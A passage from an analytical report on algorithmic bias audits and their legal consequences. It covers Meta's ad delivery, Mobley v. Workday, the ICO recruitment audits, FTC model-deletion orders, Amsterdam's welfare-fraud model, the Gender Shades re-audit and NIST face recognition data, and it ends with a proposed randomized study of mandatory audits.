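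The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, however many times it appears. Of 1,000 advertisements with more than 1,000 appearances each, the targets allow 83 to exceed the 10% limit for sex. If those 83 appeared a million times each and the others 2,000 times each, about 98% of all appearances would be in advertisements that exceeded the limit. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement permits this, but they do not show that Meta did it.

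Their experiments identified a drawback that the official reviews could not detect. Meta holds an auction each time a user is about to see an advertisement. It ranks the advertisements by multiplying each bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for quality. Suppose a landlord bids $10, and Meta expects 2% of men and 1% of women to click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents in the auction for a man and 10 cents for a woman. If a rival advertisement is worth 15 cents, only men see the landlord's. Doubling the bid for women would let both groups see it at a higher price, while halving the bid for men would leave neither group seeing it.

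Meta's real system adjusts bids in a similar way, but without receiving an individual's race or sex. Imana and colleagues ran the same real advertisements with and without the system. It reduced variance, but the advertisements reached fewer unique people for the same money. The researchers then split an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

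Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026. If that oversight ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to report its results to an outside reviewer, and any later increase in variance could easily go unnoticed.

### The Dutch and French decisions on job advertisements

The American settlement gave no rights to job seekers in Europe. In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook in the UK without asking the platform to favour either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. Global Witness found similar patterns in later tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France. It then joined women's rights groups in complaining to the Dutch and French equality bodies.

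In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Under European equality law, a complainant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the other side. This rule helped the campaigners who brought the complaint, because they could measure who saw the advertisements but could not inspect the algorithm. Meta had access to the algorithm but failed to persuade the institute that it was not discriminating.

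The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It called the system indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and asked the company to report its actions within three months.

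Neither body can fine Meta or force it to change its algorithm. The decisions also set no numerical target, so Meta might be able to say it had responded after only a small improvement. The American settlement did not make discrimination easier to prove, since the government had to bring a lawsuit, but it set targets that outsiders could test. A European regulator or court could combine the two approaches by requiring Meta to disprove discrimination and then setting a measurable limit.

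### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software, and every one rejected him. HR Dive reports that he inferred the rejections were automated because they often came immediately or in the middle of the night. In February 2023 he sued Workday. He had no audit of its software, so he has had to look for evidence through the lawsuit.

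US employment law was written mainly with employers in mind, so Mobley first had to persuade the court that the law could apply to a vendor. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). But in July 2024 it accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

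The court reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday's software, and it distinguished this from software that only applies criteria an employer has chosen. If an employer sets a vendor's program to reject everyone without a driving licence, that vendor might therefore have a better defence than one whose model determines which skills matter.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this was not a recommendation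 and that employers could ignore it or switch it off. The court replied that all the applicants shared the question of whether the scores disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave the scores.

The case could affect a very large number of people. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. That figure does not show how many of those applications an AI feature had scored, or how many of the applicants were over 40.

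In June 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, without the employer first being proven liable. Because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, applicants in other states could use the law too. The judge also allowed a claim that the software treated signs of medical leave as a reason to reject people. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not sought permission to add it.

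A ruling the month before was much less helpful to the plaintiffs, who had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. The court found that legal privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday could say publicly that it tested for bias without having to disclose what it found. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. But a company that wanted credit in court for its testing, which California's employment rules allow, would probably have to reveal the results.

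The plaintiffs also failed to get applicants' records from Workday. The court found that the records belonged to Workday's customers and that Workday had no right to demand them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. The court did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire.

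A further ruling on 6 July 2026 denied Workday an immediate appeal over whether job applicants can bring adverse impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court had still not decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools consider only job qualifications, and that employers control hiring decisions.

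The rulings show that a vendor may also be a defendant, but they do not protect the employer. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes a researcher who co-wrote the pymetrics study as saying that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". After *Mobley*, both may face legal exposure.

Private plaintiffs now have less help from the government. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but has since deleted the guidance it relied on. When the agency closed its adverse impact investigations in 2025, a former Amazon delivery driver sued to have hers reopened. A court dismissed her case and suggested that she sue Amazon instead. Plaintiffs therefore depend heavily on their own lawyers, and in January 2026 the judge in *Mobley*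 said there was evidence that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Several companies that supply AI tools for finding and screening job applicants agreed to be audited by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, often without the applicants' knowledge, and the results were not accurate enough to monitor bias properly.

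Some tools also collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely in large databases of possible candidates. The ICO could therefore address bias and consent in the same audit, which it could not have done by calculating impact ratios.

The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, at least in part. The process was much quicker than litigation. But the companies had volunteered, and their acceptance of the recommendations does not show that they carried them out. Because the ICO did not name the companies in its report, applicants cannot tell whether a particular employer's tool was among those with problems, and outside auditors cannot retest the same tool to see whether it has changed.

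### Deleting models and data

When a company has trained a model on data it should not have used, deleting only the data would let the company keep most of the benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models too. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled many users about whether face recognition was on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

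Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face data of users who had not given consent, and the models it had developed with users' pictures. It had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. This requirement is stronger than a dataset creator's request that people delete their copies, but outsiders still can't easily verify that no copy of a model survives.

The FTC objected to harm as well as data collection in its case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, the chain used face recognition in its shops to identify suspected shoplifters. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the software had wrongly matched, and the FTC alleged that false matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the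 images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

The FTC could not usually fine a company for a first violation of the consumer law it used in these cases. The largest payments for collecting faces without consent have come under state laws. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action in Illinois over software that recognised people in photographs, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar conduct. Neither case depended on whether the software worked worse for some groups, so a perfect score in a bias audit would not have been a defence.

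### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, before relying on it, then abandoned the attempt. The model scored welfare applications and flagged those that the city should investigate for possible errors or fraud. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project, after the city gave them unusual access to the model and its results.

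The developers left sex, nationality and age out of the model's inputs and chose a type of model whose workings they could inspect. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. After they reweighted the cases in the training data, the gap in the test almost disappeared.

In 2023, the city tried the adjusted model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000, and went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate.

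A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model throughout, partly because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects. Lower error rates would not have answered that objection. The pilot was still useful as an audit, because tests on past cases alone would have supported a wider launch. The city could also drop the model easily because it did not yet depend on it, whereas an employer that has dismissed half its recruiters would find it harder to drop a hiring tool.

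### What the technical repairs change

**New or reweighted data.** Amsterdam's adjustment is an example of reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a city has records of 400 investigations of foreign citizens, 200 of which found a problem (50%), and 600 of Dutch citizens, 180 of which did (30%). The overall rate is 38%. A common method gives foreign cases a weight of 0.76 if a problem was found and 1.24 if not. The corresponding weights for Dutch cases are about 1.27 and 0.89. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 38%, so the model is less likely to rely on traits associated with nationality.

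Reweighting cannot correct the original decisions about whom to investigate, and balancing the data by nationality does not balance it by sex. New applicants may also differ from the people in the old files. Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group can help, but it may mean taking more personal data from the people the system has treated worst.

The algorithm that chose patients for extra care predicted their costs. A developer could make it predict their number of chronic illnesses instead, which would help patients with many diagnoses but low costs. It would do little for someone with undiagnosed diabetes, because their record wouldn't show the illness. Predicting illnesses would be better than predicting costs, but the people it missed might well be those with the worst access to care.

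The supermarket chain could lower its cut-off. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differed slightly, advancing half of all applicants instead of a tenth raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.85. But recruiters would then have five times as many applications to read, and any bias in their choices would matter more. Lowering the cut-off only for women would avoid the extra work, but US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests because of sex or race. For police face searches, a stricter threshold reduced biased false matches but also gave forces fewer possible leads.

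**Human review.** Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 2% of another, and reviewers correct half of the mistakes in each. The rates fall to 5% and 1%, so fewer people face a wrongful investigation, but the first group is still five times as likely to face one. If the reviewers are more suspicious of the first group and correct only 30% of the mistakes against it, the rates are 7% and 1%, and the relative gap widens. People the reviewers clear may still have waited weeks for a payment. An auditor should therefore measure the reviewers' decisions and delays as well as the model's errors.

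Meta's repair shifted part of the burden to advertisers, and so to people who no longer saw their advertisements. Before accepting any such repair, an auditor needs to repeat the whole test, including for groups where the first test found no problem.

### Who has to make the repair

The records dispute in *Mobley* is one example of a wider problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations on hiring systems built from several companies' products. One firm may supply the program that reads résumés, another the ranking model and a third the platform, while the employer sets the cut-off. Each part may look unbiased on its own even if the combination rejects too many women.

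The supermarket chain could run into this with only one vendor, if the scores pass the four-fifths rule with a cut-off at the median but fail it at the chain's stricter cut-off. The vendor can then blame the cut-off while the chain blames the scores, and both would be partly right. A rejected applicant would probably not know about either.

Sharma and Molamohammadi use the term "remediation convolution" for cases in which the company legally required to correct the bias lacks the technical means to do so. An employer may be liable for discrimination involving a model that only the vendor can change. The vendor, however, cannot change the employer's settings and may never learn whom the employer hired. Vendors can also update their products without checking how the change affects a particular employer's applicants.

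Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because an auditor with the vendor's model, the employer's settings and the applicants' records could test them together, and the paper recommends such audits. The more common obstacle is that nobody has a duty to provide all three. The study also relied on published work instead of following a real complaint through a chain of suppliers, so it cannot show how often no one is held responsible.

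As a partial solution, the study recommends that contracts specify who repairs which kind of bias, how quickly and at whose expense. Employers and vendors would also log the software version and settings used for each decision. Without this record, an auditor who finds bias in March may be unable to reconstruct the system that rejected someone in January.

A small employer may have little power to negotiate over liability. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm. The committee called for an AI bill that places responsibility on whoever can best prevent it.

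That principle is sensible, but it does not always point to the developer. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that the provider of a general-purpose model often does not know how customers will use it. For example, the company behind a language model could not calculate an impact ratio for a supermarket's job applicants before the supermarket had built its screening tool. They propose that providers disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness later. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, would test the system in use.

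The vendor of a specialised hiring product knows what it will be used for and can do much more of the testing. The law could reasonably make the vendor responsible for the model and the employer responsible for its settings, and let applicants sue either. Applicants would then not have to wait for the two companies to agree on how to divide the damages.

### What the people affected received

| Case | Result for people already affected |
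|---|---|
| Meta's housing advertisements | No compensation under the settlement, and the penalty went to the government |
| Dutch and French decisions | No compensation, but a ruling they could cite in court |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | No compensation by July 2026 |
| ICO recruitment audits | No individual remedy |
| Everalbum | Deletion of some photographs and face data |
| Rite Aid | Deletion of images, but no payment |
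| Facebook in Illinois | Nearly $400 for each person who made a claim |
| Amsterdam | An end to the model, but no compensation |

Illinois stands out because its biometric privacy law lets individuals sue and sets damages of $1,000 or more for a violation. Claimants have not had to prove that they lost a job or a home. Even there, compensation may not be in cash. Clearview AI could not afford a conventional settlement of similar claims. In 2025 a court approved one that instead gave the people in its database a share in the company's future value, so they may receive more if the company does well.

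People also have to know that they are affected. Applicants aged 40 or over had until 7 March 2026 to join the case against Workday, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026). Someone who applied through an employer's own website might not have realised that it used Workday's software. People who never saw a housing advertisement on Facebook had even less chance of knowing that they were affected.

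An audit can show how many people lost out without showing who they were. The supermarket's tool passed 80 of 400 women. At the men's rate of 30% it would have passed 120, so 40 more women should have reached a recruiter, but the calculation doesn't identify which 40 of the 320 rejected women they are. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers reassess past candidates when they discover bias. The chain could have recruiters read all 320 applications and offer the best candidates an interview for the next vacancy. That would take some staff time, but it would give the rejected women another chance at the job, which none of the cases in the table provided.

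## Whether audits reduce bias

Suppose the supermarket chain publishes its impact ratio of 0.67, switches to a new version of the tool and reports a ratio of 0.85 a year later. Recruiters might still turn down the extra women who reach them, and the chain would then hire no more women than before. An audit can therefore succeed in four senses: someone publishes it, the organisation responds, the measured gap shrinks, or the organisation treats people better. Any of these can happen without the next, and most of the evidence concerns the first two.

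| Case | Published? | Response | Measured gap | Treatment of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's audit law | By few employers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gender Shades | Yes | New versions from all three companies | Much smaller | Not measured |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Yes | New delivery system | Smaller | Mixed, since advertisements reached fewer people for the same money |
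| UK police face searches | Yes, after a long delay | Stricter threshold, reversed within weeks | Smaller while the threshold lasted | Not measured |

### The re-audit of the Gender Shades companies

The best evidence on the third outcome comes from a repeat of Gender Shades, the audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs of members of parliament through the three companies' products in August 2018, 15 months after the first test. They also tested products from two companies not in the original audit: Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small company that had commented publicly on Gender Shades.

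The table gives the share of faces each product assigned to the wrong sex. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates among the four groups of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3% | 0.5% |
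| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |

Of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the test set, Microsoft's product misclassified about 56 in 2017 and 4 in 2018, while IBM's misclassified about 94 and then 46. All three companies improved without getting worse results for lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already very low. IBM's product still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women, compared with roughly one in 385 lighter-skinned men.

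The way the auditors released their findings may have helped. In December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies with the names removed, which gave them time to respond before the New York Times reported the results in February. Security researchers use a similar procedure when they find software flaws. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once pressured each of them not to fall behind. That is plausible, but testing it would require a similar audit that named only one company.

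### Did the audit cause the improvement?

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably influenced them. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement the audit caused, because nobody chose at random which companies to audit.

Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not cover, had much higher error rates in 2018 than Microsoft or Face++, but there are no 2017 figures for either company to show how much they changed. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by an average of about 22 points at the three audited companies. If Amazon's rate was 31% in both years, it made no progress without an audit, and the audit looks very effective. But if Amazon's rate fell from 51% to 31%, most of the apparent effect disappears. Kairos was also a poor control because its chief executive had read the audit and written about it.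 If the audit prompted Kairos to improve as well, the comparison would understate the effect.

Face analysis was improving quickly in any case. In the related task of recognising individuals, errors have roughly halved every two years. At that pace, IBM's error rate of 34.7% would fall to about 22.5% in 15 months, and Microsoft's 20.8% to about 13.5%. IBM's result of 17.0% is only moderately better than this trend would predict, whereas Microsoft's 1.5% is far better. This is only a rough check, because the trend comes from a different task and may not apply to darker-skinned women, but it suggests that general progress cannot explain the improvements at Microsoft and Face++.

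The companies also knew what kind of photographs the test used. The auditors had not released the photographs, but their paper explained how to reassemble the set, and IBM did so. On its own copy, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17.0% in the re-audit, but it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A company could also have tuned its product to pictures of politicians without improving it much for anyone else. Testing on a second, unseen set of faces would have shown whether this had happened, but the re-audit did not include one. The re-audit also left out faces that the software failed to detect, so missing a difficult face altogether did not count as an error.

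The re-audit did not measure the fourth outcome, because it did not follow anyone whose face the software had judged. Decisions about who could buy the technology may have mattered more. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades in demanding such limits, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

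### Face recognition since then

Later figures come from NIST, the US standards agency, which tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics* compares algorithms' error rates by people's sex, age and region of birth. The agency pairs good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region, then counts how often an algorithm wrongly accepts them as one person. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall rate of these errors is about 3 in 100,000.

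The differences between groups are still large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) analysed NIST's figures from March 2025. On average, the ten best systems wrongly matched people born in West Africa about 23 times as often as people born in Eastern Europe. The rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men, and the rate for people over 65 was 2.9 times that for people aged 20 to 35. The single best system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but this ratio is less reliable because it compares estimates for two narrow groups.

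Grother (2026) reported a newer example in *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk from June 2026. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, a 15-fold difference. A difference of this size matters little for unlocking a phone, where even the higher rate is low, but it matters more when police search millions of photographs.

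Whether the gap in error rates between groups is shrinking depends on how it is measured. If error rates of 4% and 2% fall to 2% and 1%, the difference between them halves, but one group still suffers twice as many errors. The Federation of American Scientists found that differences in percentage points have generally shrunk as software has improved, while the ratios show no consistent trend. It looked at eight leading companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST over several years. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their ratios by region, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios rose, and the other four companies had mixed results.

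All eight companies knew that NIST would publish their results, so publication alone cannot explain why some improved and others did not. It may still have helped those that wanted to improve. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that NIST's tests had helped it find and reduce racial differences. He also said that the ratio between racial groups in practice was about 1.5, far below NIST's figures. He has an obvious interest in making both statements. NIST's method also has weaknesses, since photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or cameras, and a wrongly labelled photograph can look like a false match.

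Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms. NIST also tests these algorithms publicly, but without a comparison group of untested companies, nobody can tell how much of the progress is due to testing.

None of these tests measures what happens to people after a match. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Police later admitted that they had steered the crime victim towards identifying him. A smaller gap between groups on clear portraits might not have helped him, because the picture and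 the police work were both poor. Known cases cannot establish a trend either, because many mistakes never come to light and police now use the technology more.

### The survey of 341 academic audits

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, about two-thirds of them from the proceedings of selected conferences and the rest mainly from keyword searches. They also examined audits in six other fields by choosing examples and reading the auditors' reports and websites, along with any available news coverage.

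They counted as impact any change to the system, the organisation or its wider setting that followed directly from an audit. They kept this definition deliberately broad, including cases where an audit had only drawn media attention to a neglected harm. Even so, they concluded that few audits led to real accountability, such as a recall, a redesign or a change in policy. The table summarises their findings by field.

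| Who audited | Documented results |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, with some press coverage and occasional reforms |
| Campaign groups | Lawsuits won, temporary halts, systems abolished |
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, reforms, further research |
| Government bodies | Fines and new standards |
| Companies reporting on themselves | Changed practices and promises of further change |
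| Law firms | Reforms, abolished systems and forced disclosure, mainly through one non-profit firm |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear, though one influenced policy |

Auditors whose work led to change tended to name a specific product and company, make concrete demands, attract publicity and work with the people affected. Foxglove, the non-profit law firm in the table, did all of this. Its work contributed to the UK abandoning an algorithm that graded school-leavers and another that sorted visa applications. Academic audits more often ended with a publication. Many had authors from large technology companies, and few included demands for wider change. The word "accountability" appeared in the abstracts of only 14% of academic audits of products and models, and 9% of audits of datasets.

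Of the 15 abstracts on what the survey calls ecosystem audits, which study the people and institutions around a system, five (33%) mentioned accountability. One of these audits included workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child-welfare algorithms. The sample is small, and a mention of accountability in an abstract does not show that the audit achieved it.

The survey's main limit is that it judged impact from documented cases. A consultancy's confidential report may have led a client to fix a serious problem without any outsider knowing, while campaign groups have good reason to publicize their successes. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. Above all, auditors do not choose their targets or methods at random. Journalists may prefer systems that are already causing a scandal, which a government may be close to dropping even without an audit. It is sensible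 for auditors to adopt the listed traits, but doing so would not necessarily produce the same results.

### The case that audits do harm

Some critics think audits can be worse than useless. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), an essay on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes how a company that hires a reputable auditor can point to the report if someone sues, tell the public that its system is fair and reassure its own staff. Regulators may decide they need not look further. If the report finds bias, the company can often acknowledge it and carry on, because nothing obliges it to act.

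In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, argued more broadly that audits require companies to follow procedures instead of setting firm limits on what they may do, and that large companies can absorb the expense. Technology companies have therefore taken a lead in developing audit tools, while the work of holding them to account falls mainly on those with the fewest resources. A woman whom the supermarket's tool rejected would have to learn that the tool existed, find the audit, understand an impact ratio and then pay a lawyer. The institute also fears that audits draw attention away from whether a system should be used at all, even if it works perfectly.

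The claim that audits legitimise harmful systems implies that those systems last longer, or spread further, because they were audited. Companies do use audits to gain legitimacy, as HireVue and Clearview did when they publicised favourable results. But those cases do not show that customers would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured whether audited systems last longer than similar unaudited ones. The complaint about the burden is easier to support. Six researchers needed hundreds of hours to find New York's published audits, and few job applicants could do the same.

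Defenders of audits reply that courts and regulators can do little without evidence. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums, and the recall or redesign of several systems. In the Dutch case against Meta over job advertisements, campaigners had the burden of proof at first, but their evidence was enough to shift it to the company.

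Critics and defenders of audits disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly have different audits in mind. The critics' best examples are audits that companies commission and control, while the defenders' are audits by outsiders. The AI Now Institute, a critic, describes outside audits, including Gender Shades, as pivotal in building opposition to harmful systems. Raji and colleagues, who defend audits, think that audits alone are unlikely to bring accountability.

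Critics worry that audit laws take the place of stronger rules, but this is still disputed. Gender Shades seems to have helped bring about stronger rules, since campaigners used it to argue for limits on police face recognition, and several US cities later banned the practice. A law that lets a company choose its own auditor could more easily become a substitute for such limits. The critics' concern is reasonable in the case of New York's law, because it sets no passing threshold.

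### What a convincing test would need

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a causal study of mandatory AI bias audits. New York's law would be hard to study this way, mainly because there is no central record of selection rates before or after it took effect.

A government could learn much more by introducing an audit requirement in stages. Suppose 300 employers in a state use hiring tools, and a lottery decides which 100 must have an audit in the first year and which must wait until the second or third. Starting a year before the first audits, all 300 would have to give a public agency their hiring records, including applicants' self-reported sex and race.

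Suppose that at the start men's interview rate is 6 percentage points higher than women's in both groups of employers. After a year, the gap is 3 points at the audited employers and 5 points at those still waiting. The estimated effect of the audits is:

(6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2 percentage points

A study of only the audited employers would have attributed all 3 points to the audits. The lottery matters because employers that volunteer for an early audit may already be working to reduce bias.

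Even 300 employers would be only just enough. If the change in the gap typically varies by 8 points from one employer to another (its standard deviation), the margin of error is:

1.96 × 8 × √(1/100 + 1/200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

Shared vendors would make the test harder. If an audit at one employer leads the vendor to repair its tool, the vendor's other customers still waiting for an audit will benefit too, and the comparison will understate the effect. The lottery could select vendors instead of employers, but there are far fewer of them. With 10 vendors in the first group and 20 waiting, the same formula gives a margin of about 6 points. The true margin would probably be smaller, because results averaged across a vendor's customers should vary less than those of single employers. Several states might still have to pool their results.

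The analysis would also have to keep every employer in its original group, including any that dropped its tool or changed how it used the scores. Otherwise, the employers with the worst results could leave the study and make the audits look more effective than they were. The agency should measure several outcomes:

- whether the employer published the audit and what it changed afterwards;
- the gap in each job, for every stage from the first screening to the job offer;
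- how many people in each group got jobs, and at what pay;
- how the employer treats matched fictitious applicants, whom it does not know about in advance.

The last of these would guard against employers that improve only the figures they have to report. It would also work where many real applicants left their race blank.

The agency could use a second lottery to choose which audits to publish immediately and which to release only at the end of the study. This would test the survey's finding that publicity matters. It could also test the critics' claim about legitimacy, if the agency recorded whether employers with favourable published audits kept their tools longer, used them for more jobs or faced fewer complaints.

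Making some applicants wait for protection raises an ethical objection. But governments often phase in new rules, and New York twice delayed its law for everyone without learning anything from the delay. The agency would still have to step in if the records showed serious discrimination at an employer on the waiting list, even though this would weaken the comparison.

The EU plans to apply its rules for hiring tools everywhere at once in December 2027, which would leave no employers waiting to be covered as a comparison group. Member states could still start collecting selection rates now. Without figures from before the rules apply, researchers will not be able to measure change among European employers, just as they could not for Amazon and Kairos.
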